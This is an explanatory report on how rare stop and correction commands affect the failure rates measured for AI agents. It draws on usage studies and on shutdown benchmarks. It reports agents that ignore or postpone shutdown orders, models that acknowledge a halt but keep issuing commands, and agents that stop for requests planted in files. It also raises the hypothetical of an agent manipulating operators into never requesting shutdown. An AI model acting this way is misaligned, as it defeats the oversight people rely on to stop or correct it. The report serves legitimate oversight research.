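# How rare stop and correction commands affect estimates of AI failure rates

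## Oversight events, their base rates and the failure rate they produce

People who run artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually have some way to stop them. A user can press a stop button while a chatbot is writing, and an engineer can halt a coding agent, which is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). These controls don't help much if the system keeps going anyway, so developers and outside researchers try to measure how often that happens.

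Some of these commands, especially emergency stops, are probably very rare in ordinary use, so testers generally have to stage them to observe how an agent responds. The same system's failure rate can therefore differ by a factor of many thousands between staged commands and a day of ordinary traffic, even when both rates are correct. Converting one rate to the other requires estimation, and the first step is deciding what to count.

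### Shutdown, interruption and correction

An oversight event is a command or action that a person or authorised system uses to stop, pause or correct an AI system. There are three kinds.

A shutdown command tells an agent to end its run. For example, if a company's servers fail at night, the engineer on duty might order a coding agent to terminate so that its machines are free for the repair. The agent complies if it does no more work on its task. In *ShutdownMod*, a method for placing shutdown requests in recorded agent sessions, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave agents explicit commands for stopping, postponing and refusing. They counted postponing, refusing and simply carrying on as non-compliance. Carrying on is the easiest to overlook. On the two sets of benchmark tasks they used, most non-compliant agents just issued the next task command without registering a refusal.

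An interruption halts work that may later resume. For example, a user watching an agent clear out an inbox sees it start on the wrong folder and presses pause. The agent fails if it deletes any more messages, even if it does so to finish the current batch or while arguing with the user. Some cases are borderline because an instant halt can leave things in a mess. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard halt signal for agents working on servers. After the signal, an agent may take the minimal step needed to reach a safe state, but it may not continue just because its task is unfinished. An evaluator has to decide beforehand which steps this exception covers, because the measured failure rate depends on that decision.

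A correction changes what the system is doing without ending the work, such as "use the test database, not the live one". Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published statement of how its models should behave, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal authority. An agent that keeps writing to the live database has therefore failed, even though it is following the earlier instruction. An agent that finishes its changes to the live database before switching has also failed, because it postponed the correction.

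For any of the three, a system can say it is complying without doing so. Munirathinam scored words and actions separately. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were checking a server's health when a halt message arrived in their conversation. They acknowledged it in 20 of 20 runs but stopped in none, issuing about 2.5 further commands on average. These are old models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same set-up, so the result is better evidence for scoring words and actions separately than for how agents behave now. A system that objects but then stops counts as compliant. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to express strong disagreement with a stop, but not to lie or sabotage to prevent one.

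Scoring choices like these can noticeably change the measured failure rate. Biyani and colleagues replayed recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses whose stated reasons they classified, the agent accepted the order but then picked the "postpone" command, without asking for more time. One could fairly call that a misunderstanding of the interface. Counting those responses as stops would lower the measured failure rate on these conversations by a little under a fifth.

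### Rates per session and rates per command

Every rate needs a denominator. The exposure unit is whatever the rate is counted over, such as a turn of conversation, a session, a tool call or an hour of running. Three quantities follow from it:

- The event rate, π, is the share of exposure units in which a given kind of oversight event occurs.
- The failure per event, f, is the probability that the system does not comply, given that a genuine oversight event has occurred.
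- The overall failure rate is the probability, per exposure unit, that an event occurs and the system fails to comply. By the ordinary rule for joint probabilities it is the product πf.

An invented example shows how much the failure rate per stop command can differ from the failure rate per session. A service handles 10 million sessions a day. One session in 100,000 contains a single genuine emergency stop command, and the system fails to comply with 1.4% of these commands.

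| Invented example | Sessions | Genuine emergency stops | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day of traffic | 10,000,000 | 100 | 1.4 |
| A uniform random sample | 1,300,000 | 13 | 0.18 |

The service looks very reliable per session, with 1.4 failures in 10 million, but it fails on about one in 71 commands, a rate few people would accept from an emergency stop. The per-session rate, πf, is useful for estimating how many incidents to expect this week, while an engineer about to press the button needs the per-command rate, f.

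The sample in the second row contains 1.3 million sessions but is nearly useless for estimating f. The expected number of failures is 0.18, so about five in six such samples would contain none, even though the system ignores one emergency stop in 71.

The event rate in the example is invented, but the 1.4% non-compliance rate matches what Biyani and colleagues found on the recorded developer conversations, pooled over seven models. The rate varied between models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 6.1% of the time, and four of the seven models showed no failures. At Qwen's rate, the service in the example would have about six failures a day.

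A low overall failure rate, πf, is also ambiguous, because it can result from a low f or from a π so small that almost any f would give a low rate. A system that ignored every emergency stop but received only 1.4 a day would have exactly the same πf as the one in the table.

Changing the exposure unit changes π but not f, at least in simple cases. If the average session in the example had 20 turns, the event rate would be 1 in 2 million turns and f would still be 1.4%. Repeated commands complicate this. Suppose a user types "stop" three times because the agent ignored the first two. This is two failures in three events if evaluators count commands, but only one event if they count sessions, and whether that event is a failure depends on whether they accept a late stop. Published rates are hard to compare unless the evaluators say which rule they used.

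Pooling different kinds of oversight event can hide failures on the kind that matters most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users correct the system in 1 session out of 20 and it fails on 0.5% of corrections, while emergency stops remain at 1 in 100,000 sessions and it fails on 20% of those. A day's traffic then contains 500,000 corrections with 2,500 failures, and 100 emergency stops with 20 failures. The pooled failure rate is about 0.5% per event, which hides the 20% failure rate on emergency stops, so each kind of event needs its own π and f.

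The event rate counts the commands people gave, not the commands the situation called for. Perez describes an escalator accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, in which riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button. The escalator did not fail to comply, because nobody gave it a command until a transit employee halted it. Something similar seems common with AI. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. A system could even lower its own π. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant on their test. Neither f nor πf captures harm that occurs when nobody gives a command.

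### The false stop

An agent that stops whenever any text tells it to would have an f of zero, but it would also make false stops. A false stop is stopping on a request that came from no authorised person or system, such as a sentence a stranger has hidden in a web page or data file that the agent reads. OpenAI's rule is that tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a legitimate instruction grants it. Anthropic likewise limits Claude's deference to legitimate principals, its term for the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, and excludes, for example, anyone who has stolen the model.

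False stops also do damage. An agent that halts midway through moving customer records may leave two incomplete databases in place of one good one, and Anthropic warns that an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. An agent that always stops would have an f of zero, but one could achieve that by not running the agent at all. Anyone able to put text in front of such an agent could also switch it off.

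When current models cannot check where a request came from, those that disobey fewer genuine requests seem to obey more planted ones. Biyani and colleagues tested this condition on a set of command-line tasks, with some requests planted in files and query results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disobeyed only 4.0% of genuine requests but stopped for 26 of 32 planted ones, while Qwen disobeyed 47.5% of genuine requests and stopped for none of the planted ones. The pattern does not always hold, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both counts, disobeying 6.7% of genuine requests and stopping for 5 of 32 planted ones.

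Base rates also matter for false stops. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the invented service's sessions contains a planted stop request, and that the agent obeys 5% of these requests. The agent would then make 50 false stops a day, compared with 1.4 failures to comply, and about a third of all its stops would be false. An evaluator who reports f without the false-stop rate omits what may be the more common error.

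### Training, tests and deployment

Predicting how a system will respond to oversight involves three distributions of cases: the training data, which shaped its behaviour; the tests, which produced the measured f; and deployment, where people want to apply that figure. Statisticians call the distribution used to measure a quantity the source, and the one to which they apply the result the target. OpenAI concedes that its test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and gives this as a reason to keep the ability to pause or roll back a model after release.

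The mismatch can take several forms, which call for different remedies. Here, the input is all the information available to the agent, and the class is whether that input includes a genuine stop command. The standard names for these forms also apply to large language models, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same scheme to classify their failures under changed conditions.

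Prior shift, or label shift, is a change in how common each class is without a change in what its members look like. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of pneumonia, which might affect 0.1% of patients in one season and several per cent in an outbreak, though it looks the same on an X-ray. The same shift occurs in oversight when half the sessions in a test contain a stop command but only 1 in 100,000 does in deployment. Clear commands remain clear, but an ambiguous message becomes much less likely to be a genuine stop. Suppose the message "that's enough, thanks" appears in one in five genuine stops and one in a thousand other sessions. In the test, a session with that message has a 99.5% chance of being a genuine stop. In 10 million deployment sessions, the message appears in 20 genuine stops and about 10,000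 ordinary sessions, so the chance is 0.2%.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer for each input unchanged. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons, where a cat is still a cat. Similarly, a test might use formal orders in English while real users shout half-sentences in Portuguese through a microphone, and every one of those is still an order to stop. But an agent may obey some wordings more reliably than others. In the developer conversations of Biyani and colleagues, agents disobeyed 2.7% of plain requests to stop now, but only 0.3% of notices that the requesting team had cancelled the task. A change in the mix of wordings would therefore change the average f even if the agent stayed the same.

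Concept shift is a change in the correct response to the same input. Imagine a firm where any engineer may halt the deployment agent by posting in a shared channel, until a new policy says that only signed orders from the operations desk count. If an engineer posts the same words in the channel the next day, stopping is now a false stop. Logs of the messages would show nothing unusual, so somebody has to tell the evaluator that the policy changed. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of shift detection for models that work on tables of data, scrambling the correct answers while leaving the inputs unchanged destroyed accuracy, but a detector that monitored the inputs stayed at its no-shift baseline.

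Telling prior shift from covariate shift is also harder than the definitions suggest. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, in its setting, data alone cannot separate the two, so choosing between them requires knowing how the cases arise. Lipton and colleagues suggest that prior shift suits problems where the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Oversight fits this only in part. A person's decision to stop the agent causes the command they type, but they often make that decision because of something the agent has just done, which is also in the input.

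## How often AI systems are stopped or corrected in use, in training and in tests

An evaluator needs the event rate in both the source and the target to calculate the size of a prior shift. Researchers now have decent figures for how often people interrupt and correct coding agents in ordinary work. Testers know exactly how often emergency stops occur in their tests, because they put them there, but the rates in real use and in training data are mostly unknown.

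### Interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn starts when a developer sends a request and lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. During the turn, the agent works through a series of tool calls, which are single steps such as running a command or editing a file. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

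Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns. More experienced users did so in around 9%, even though they also gave the agent more freedom. Full auto-approval lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%.

Anthropic thinks the two trends go together because users who review each step before it runs can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more input anyway. Whatever the cause, the event rate for one product nearly doubled between two groups of users, so a service's event rate could rise as its users gain experience, even if the model doesn't change.

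Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is compatible with the finding that more experienced users interrupt more often per turn. That finding compares users with different amounts of experience, whereas the staff figures are per session and track one company over time. If sessions came to need fewer turns, interventions per session could fall even while interruptions per turn rose.

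Most of these interruptions were mundane. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, and published the most common ones:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
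| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

A user who stops an answer because they have read enough is technically exercising oversight, but nobody worries that the system will resist this kind of stop.

These interruptions are also weak evidence about compliance. Presumably the surrounding software ends the turn, not the model, so the model has little opportunity to disobey the interruption itself. It can still fail afterwards, for example by resuming the same deletion as soon as the user types a new message, but an evaluator would have to look at the next turn to find out. Counting interruptions therefore gives π but not f.

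### Refused permissions and automated blocks

Users can also stop a coding agent by refusing it permission. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users were by then refusing 3% of these prompts, but they refused 39% of plans, which are outlines of the work that the agent presents before starting.

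The permission figures are already out of date. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In this mode, an automated classifier checks the agent's steps and blocks risky ones, so people have far fewer prompts to refuse. Even before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped the prompts. The rate of human stops and corrections per session probably fell sharply that month for reasons unrelated to the model or to what users wanted from it.

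The classifier is an authorised system that stops individual actions, so its blocks also count as oversight events. At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode early, about 10% of sessions from mid-May onwards contained at least one block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's software stops the model and hands over to the user. If no user is present, it terminates the run. This termination is about the closest thing in ordinary use to an authorised system shutting an agent down, but neither post reports how often it happens. Even a good count would only help estimate π, because the software carries out the termination, as it does with interruptions.

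People often fail to order a stop when one is needed. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work in a coding environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would. Still, if real users behave similarly, they approve most of the dangerous commands they see.

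### Interruptions and pushback in public code repositories

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of coding sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool, Entire, and published the logs alongside their code. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Biyani and colleagues took their recorded developer conversations from this dataset.

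Baumann and colleagues calculated their oversight rates from Claude Code sessions only, about 69% of the data, to allow a comparison with Anthropic's study. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they pushed back, meaning they sent a message that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that the work was broken. They did one or the other in about 50% of turns. Sessions in the whole dataset averaged nearly 13 prompts. If Claude Code sessions are about as long, these rates come to roughly 0.6 interruptions and 6 pushbacks per session.

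These events look as mundane as Anthropic's. In one, a user asked for a change to a README file, and when the agent started running installation commands, the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends planning and begins the work, although this tool accounts for only 0.1% of all calls. In these turns, users had read the plan and wanted something different before any code changed.

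The interruption rate is more reliable than the pushback rate, because the session logs record interruptions directly. A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, judged whether each remaining message was pushback. On 100 messages that two people had also labelled, it agreed with them 79% of the time. If it was also wrong on 21% of the full dataset, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from 25%, if every error was a false alarm, to 67%, if every error was a miss. Errors in the two directions probably cancel to some extent, so the estimate of 46% may not be far off, but the uncertainty is large. The labelling instructions also favoured pushback when a message contained words like "undo" or "wrong".

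Pushback also includes more than corrections. A user who writes "I get a 404 now" is reporting a fault, and people could disagree about whether that counts as changing what the system is doing. A strict count of corrections would be lower than 46%, but still far higher than the interruption rate.

### Where the two coding studies disagree

The two studies give similar interruption rates but differ on how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that its pauses increased faster than interruptions as tasks became more complex. In SWE-chat, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that this was so far below Anthropic's result.

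Different counting methods may explain some of the gap. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted the agent's uses of a tool for asking the user structured questions. The dataset contains 8,601 calls to that tool, or 3.8 per 100 prompts, which roughly fits this reading. Anthropic had Claude read the pauses and group them by reason, such as offering a choice of approaches, requesting passwords or access, or seeking approval. An agent that ends its reply with a question might count as pausing by Anthropic's method but not by Baumann and colleagues'.

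The samples also differ. Anthropic covered all interactive use of Claude Code, while SWE-chat covers 589 people who chose to publish their sessions. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The periods barely overlap, since SWE-chat runs from January to September 2026. SWE-chat also leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, because these are never made public. It is therefore probably missing some sessions in which a user gave up and killed the agent, so 4.5% may be an underestimate.

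Neither study is a good guide to agents that run unsupervised. Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' own software made through its public interface, and estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way. The figure was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). The company regards the 73% as an upper bound because its classifier tended to falsely detect human involvement, so at least a quarter of the calls came from agents that nobody was supervising. Such agents must have a mid-turn interruption rate close to zero, however often they do something that warrants interruption.

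### Corrections in chat

People correct ordinary chatbots too, but the published rates are easy to misread. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) examined the first 300 conversations with more than one user message in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They removed conversations that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 (35%) contained feedback on the chatbot's answers, with 101 cases in total.

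In 31 cases of this feedback, or about 14 per 100 conversations, the user told the chatbot it was wrong. In the rest, the user repeated or rephrased the request (37 cases), asked for something missing from the answer (24) or gave praise (9). This rate excludes conversations with a single user message, which cannot contain feedback of this kind. Only about a third of the full collection had a second user message, so the rate of explicit correction over all conversations would be nearer 5 per 100.

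Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reported much higher rates, with feedback in more than half of the user messages later in a conversation. They labelled every user message after the first in 74 LMSYS conversations and found feedback in 43 of the 74 second messages, or 58%. But they had reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, which inflated the rate. If the rest of the original 223 conversations had no feedback in the second message, the rate across all of them is 43 in 223, or 19%, a third of the rate in the selected 74.

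The study's other sample does not have this problem, but it contains only 34 conversations. Liu and colleagues drew them at random from WildChat, whose users received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. Feedback appeared in 165 of the 179 later messages (92%). Nearly half of those messages were the fifth or later in their conversation, so a few long conversations strongly affect the rate. The rate is also high partly because the study defines feedback broadly, counting even a request for more detail as negative feedback.

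Neither team had a category for telling the chatbot to stop. Even with one, text logs like these would miss most interruptions, because a user who presses the stop button during a reply leaves no message to label.

### Shutdown and emergency stops

None of these usage studies gives a rate for genuine shutdown commands or emergency stops. The closest data are Anthropic's list of reasons for interrupting, which covers 68% of interruptions. If the other 32% were all emergencies, which is implausible, emergencies would occur in about 3% of experienced users' turns. Some real emergencies might also fall under the published reasons, since "doing too much" could describe an agent that is deleting the wrong files. The data are compatible with one emergency stop in 1,000 turns or one in 10 million, and the figure of 1 in 100,000 sessions used earlier is still invented.

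Emergency stops would be hard to count even with full access to the logs. In an emergency, a user might close the program or disconnect the machine, and neither leaves a command in the conversation. Such events are probably among the abandoned sessions missing from SWE-chat. To protect privacy, Anthropic also drops any group of behaviour that involves too few calls or customers from its analysis of tool calls. A similar rule for interruptions could easily hide a rare kind of stop. Searching the public SWE-chat prompts for genuine orders to shut down would at least be a start.

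SWE-chat alone must contain several thousand interruptions, enough to study what agents do after one without staging any. This evidence can only partly substitute for data on emergency stops, because an agent that follows "use the other file" may behave differently when the message ends its task.

### Stop and correction commands in training data

There is even less evidence about training data. Baumann and colleagues compared SWE-chat with ten other public datasets of coding-agent work. Eight of these contain records of agents using tools, and researchers built several of the eight specifically for training. None of the ten contains prompts from human users, so the agents in these records never receive an order to stop unless the datasets' creators added artificial prompts.

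The leading companies' training data may look different, because these companies have large private logs and can write as many artificial stop commands as they like. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, which is a related behaviour, but gives no count of the stop or correction commands Claude sees in training.

Knowing the rate of corrections in chat logs would not tell us the rate in training, because developers process the logs first and can remove nearly all of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to extract about 174,000 pieces of feedback from the LMSYS conversations, with roughly 15 negative examples for each positive one. In the conversations they had labelled by hand, only 43% of the extracted cases were right. Their main training runs used only the positive examples, which removed the corrections. Liu and colleagues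 used users' complaints to generate better answers to the earlier requests, so that a model could learn to give those answers the first time.

### Event rates built into tests

In a test, the designer sets the event rate, deliberately or by default, and the default is usually zero. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real problems in software projects, and Terminal-Bench sets them tasks on a command line. Both give the agent a fixed request, and *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither includes user feedback during the task. An agent can get a perfect score on either without receiving a correction, so the scores contain no direct information about f.

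Wu and colleagues built SWE-Together to make such tests more like real work. They turned 109 recorded sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat, into tasks in which a language model plays the user. After each completed turn, this simulated user either sends a message or stays silent. It cannot interrupt mid-turn, a limitation the team acknowledges, so the rate of such interruptions is zero.

The number of corrections in SWE-Together depends partly on which agent is being tested. The average, which counts an explicit correction as 1 and a gentle nudge as 0.2, ranged from 1.38 per run for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.17 for MiniMax 2.7. Across the seven models, those that solved more tasks tended to need fewer corrections (a correlation of -0.92). Both averages are well below the roughly 6 pushbacks per session in SWE-chat, although the definitions differ and SWE-Together uses a small, carefully filtered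 selection of sessions.

The simulated user may also correct the agent too rarely. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with several simulated users, including the one from SWE-Together. In 96.1% of its replays, the SWE-Together simulator at some point just accepted the agent's work or told it to continue without steering it. The paper's own simulator did this in only 5.6% of replays, but in 52.2% it asked for extra work that the real user had never requested. A simulated user that sounds realistic can still produce an event rate that is too high or too low. The study used only sessions in which the real user had pushed back at least once. This suited a test of whether simulators react sensibly when an agent avoids the original mistake, but it would inflate any event rate taken from these tasks.

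In SWE-INTERACT, a test with 75 coding tasks, the simulated user replies only when the agent contacts it, so it cannot interrupt, and an agent that never contacted it would never be corrected. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) report an average of about 7 user messages per run. The average is this high partly because they instructed the simulator to behave like the demanding developers who are common in SWE-chat. With a neutral simulator and the same tasks, four of the five models exchanged 3.3 to 4.0 messages with the user, compared with 6.5 to 7.8 with the demanding one. The fifth model, Kimi K2.6, exchanged only about 3 because it usually submitted its work after the first correction. Not every message is a correction, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much a few paragraphs of instructions can change the correction rate.

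Some tests do insert messages while the agent is working. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) noted that most tests of long tasks don't include interruptions, so they built InterruptBench from 165 web tasks. They first let the agent complete a run undisturbed to count its actions, then replayed the run and inserted a message partway through, by default after 60% of the actions. The message adds a requirement, fixes a mistake in the request or withdraws a detail, and some runs have two or three messages. Despite the benchmark's name, this report counts these messages as corrections because the agent never has to halt.

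In InterruptBench, runs in which the user's message added a requirement averaged 10 to 15 actions, depending on the model, so one message per run is a rate of 7% to 10% per action. SWE-chat, which covers real use, has nearly 9 tool calls per prompt and interruptions in 4.5% of turns, or about one interruption per 190 tool calls (0.5%). The test rate is more than ten times the real one, though the comparison is rough because InterruptBench involves browsing websites and SWE-chat involves writing code.

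Shutdown tests are much further from ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues put one stop request into every trial. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each, for a total of 63,000 trials. Munirathinam's test of a halt signal also sent the signal in every run. If genuine emergency stops occurred in 1 session in 100,000, collecting 63,000 of them from ordinary traffic would take about 6.3 billion sessions.

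### Rates by type of event

The table below gives rates for training, tests and use. "Unknown" means that none of the work discussed above gives a figure. The per-session averages for SWE-chat are rough calculations from its totals. Rates in different rows are directly comparable only if they share an exposure unit.

| Event | Exposure unit | Training | Tests | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown or emergency stop | Run or session | Unknown | 0 in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench; 1 in the trials of Biyani and colleagues | Unknown |
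| Interruption during a turn | Turn | Unknown | 0 in SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT | 4.5% (Baumann and colleagues); 5% to 9% (Anthropic) |
| Interruption during a turn | Run or session | Unknown | 0 in SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT | About 0.6 on average in SWE-chat |
| Correction or other pushback, coding | Turn | Unknown | Unknown | About 46% (Baumann and colleagues) |
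| Correction or other pushback, coding | Run or session | Unknown | 0 in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench; 1.4 to 2.2, weighted, in SWE-Together | About 6 on average in SWE-chat |
| Correction during a web task | Run or session | Unknown | 1 to 3 in InterruptBench | Unknown |
| Explicit correction, chat | Conversation with at least two user messages | Unknown | Unknown | About 14 per 100 in LMSYS (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) |
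| Refusal of a single step | Permission prompt | Unknown | Unknown | 3% (Anthropic) |
| Refusal of a plan | Plan presented | Unknown | Unknown | 39% (Anthropic) |
| At least one automated block | Session | Unknown | Unknown | About 10% at one company (Anthropic) |

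## When a failure rate measured in tests carries over to deployment

Shutdown tests can be a good guide to deployment even though stop commands are far more common in the tests. If the test sessions that contain a stop command resemble the real sessions that contain one, the failure rate per event, f, is the same in both, and an evaluator only has to replace the tests' event rate, π, with the deployment rate. The mathematics of prior shift shows what has to match. It also provides ways to estimate π from unlabelled logs, but these mostly don't work when the event is very rare.

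### Why the failure per event stays the same

Let y be the kind of oversight event in a session: shutdown, interruption, correction or none. Let x be everything the agent sees up to and including the command, such as its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation, the files it has read and the command itself. Write p for probabilities in the source (here, the test) and q for probabilities in the target (deployment). The prior-shift assumption is then:

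p(x | y) = q(x | y) for every x and y

In other words, test sessions with a shutdown command are a fair sample of real sessions with one, and the same is true of the other kinds of session.

Lipton and colleagues prove a short lemma from this assumption. If a fixed classifier labels cases from both distributions, then within each class it gives each label equally often in the source and the target. The proof works for an agent too:

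1. The agent learns about y only through x. Once x is fixed, its probability of failing to comply, r(x), is the same in a test as in deployment.
2. The failure per event in the test is the average of r(x) over test sessions with that kind of event, or Σ r(x) p(x | y).
3. The failure per event in deployment is Σ r(x) q(x | y). Since p(x | y) = q(x | y), the two sums are equal term by term.

The lemma holds even if the agent behaves randomly, as language models usually do, or works out y incorrectly. It also holds if a planted request looks identical to a genuine one, in which case the agent will treat the two alike. But the agent must be the same in tests and deployment, because a new model version or a different sampling temperature changes r(x), and the old f no longer applies. For failures that unfold over several steps, what happens after the command must also be alike in the two settings,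 since an agent might halt and then resume when a monitoring alert arrives.

For f to carry over, only the test sessions that contain the event have to match those in deployment. The ordinary test sessions don't affect f, even if they are unrealistic.

Even for sessions with the event, an approximate match can be good enough. Suppose that 2% of real emergency stops are of a kind the test left out, such as commands shouted over background noise, and that the other 98% match the test. If f was 1.4% in the test, it is at most about 3.4% in deployment, even if the agent ignores every command of the missing kind. That is a large relative error but still a useful upper limit. Whether real commands resemble staged ones this closely is an empirical question, and a later section gives reasons an agent might respond to them differently.

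### Correcting an overall rate with importance weights

A test's overall failure rate depends on how many events the designer put in, so an evaluator has to reweight it before applying it to deployment. Under prior shift, the importance weight of a session depends only on its class:

w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

The corrected overall rate is the sum of w(y) p(y) f(y) over the kinds of event, which simplifies to the sum of q(y) f(y).

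Suppose a test has 1,000 sessions, of which 500 contain an emergency stop, and the agent fails to comply in 7 of those 500. The test's overall failure rate is 0.7% per session. If emergency stops occur in 1 in 100,000 real sessions, each of the 500 gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The corrected rate is 7 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 1.4 failures per 10 million sessions. With only one kind of event, weighting gives the same result as πf, the formula used for the invented service described earlier.

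How often each kind of event occurs matters when a test pools several kinds. In the earlier example, corrections occurred in 1 session out of 20 and had a 0.5% failure rate, while emergency stops occurred in 1 session out of 100,000 and had a 20% failure rate. A test with equal numbers of each would give a pooled failure rate of 10.25% per event. An evaluator who multiplied this rate by the total number of events in a day would predict about 51,000 failures instead of 2,520. Multiplying each kind's failure rate by its own daily number of events, then adding the results, gives the correct figure. The same method works for different types of stop request within one kind, as the next section describes.

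The weights q(y) / p(y) can be computed only if every class found in deployment also occurs in the source, because p(y) is zero for a missing class. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench contain no stop commands, so no weighting of their results can produce a failure rate for stops.

### Estimating the event rate from unlabelled logs

An evaluator who wants πf still needs π, and 10 million sessions a day are too many to read. The usual approach is to run a detector over the logs, such as a keyword search or a language model that guesses whether each session contains a genuine stop command. The detector makes mistakes, so counting its flags would give the wrong answer, but an evaluator who knows how often it makes each kind of mistake can try to correct the count.

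Lipton and colleagues' method, Black Box Shift Estimation, does this for any number of classes. It needs only the detector's outputs, and the detector can be biased or inaccurate. For example, with two classes, a detector might have 95% sensitivity, meaning it flags 95% of sessions with a genuine stop, and a 1% false-positive rate, meaning it flags 1% of sessions without one.

The evaluator starts by running the detector on labelled source sessions and recording how often each combination of flag and true class occurs. This table is the confusion matrix. If half the source sessions contain a stop, it looks like this:

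| Share of all source sessions | Genuine stop | No genuine stop |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5% | 0.5% |
| Not flagged | 2.5% | 49.5% |

The evaluator then runs the same detector on the deployment logs and counts the flags. Suppose the true π is 0.0001, or 1 session in 10,000. The detector flags 95% of those sessions and 1% of the rest, which comes to 1.0094% of all sessions.

Every flag in deployment comes from one of the two classes. By the lemma, the detector flags each class as often as it did in the source, so rescaling each column of the table by its importance weight should reproduce the deployment counts. This gives two equations in two unknowns:

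- 0.475 w(stop) + 0.005 w(none) = 0.010094
- 0.025 w(stop) + 0.495 w(none) = 0.989906

The solution is w(stop) = 0.0002 and w(none) = 1.9998. Multiplying w(stop) by the source share of 0.5 gives π = 0.0001, which is correct. With k classes, the evaluator solves k equations by inverting the matrix.

For two classes, the result reduces to an older formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it out for language models that grade other models' outputs. In terms of the detector, it is:

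π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

### The expectation-maximisation method

Counting flags discards information, because a session the detector is barely suspicious of counts the same as an obvious stop. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method that uses the detector's probabilities instead. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, set out its steps, which are roughly as follows:

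1. Guess the class shares in deployment, for example by starting from the source shares.
2. For each logged session, multiply the detector's probability for each class by the guessed share divided by the source share. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average these adjusted probabilities over all the sessions to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

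Step 2 uses the same calculation as the earlier example, in which the message "that's enough, thanks" had a 99.5% chance of being a genuine stop in a test but a 0.2% chance in deployment. The event rate was known in that example, but here it has to be estimated.

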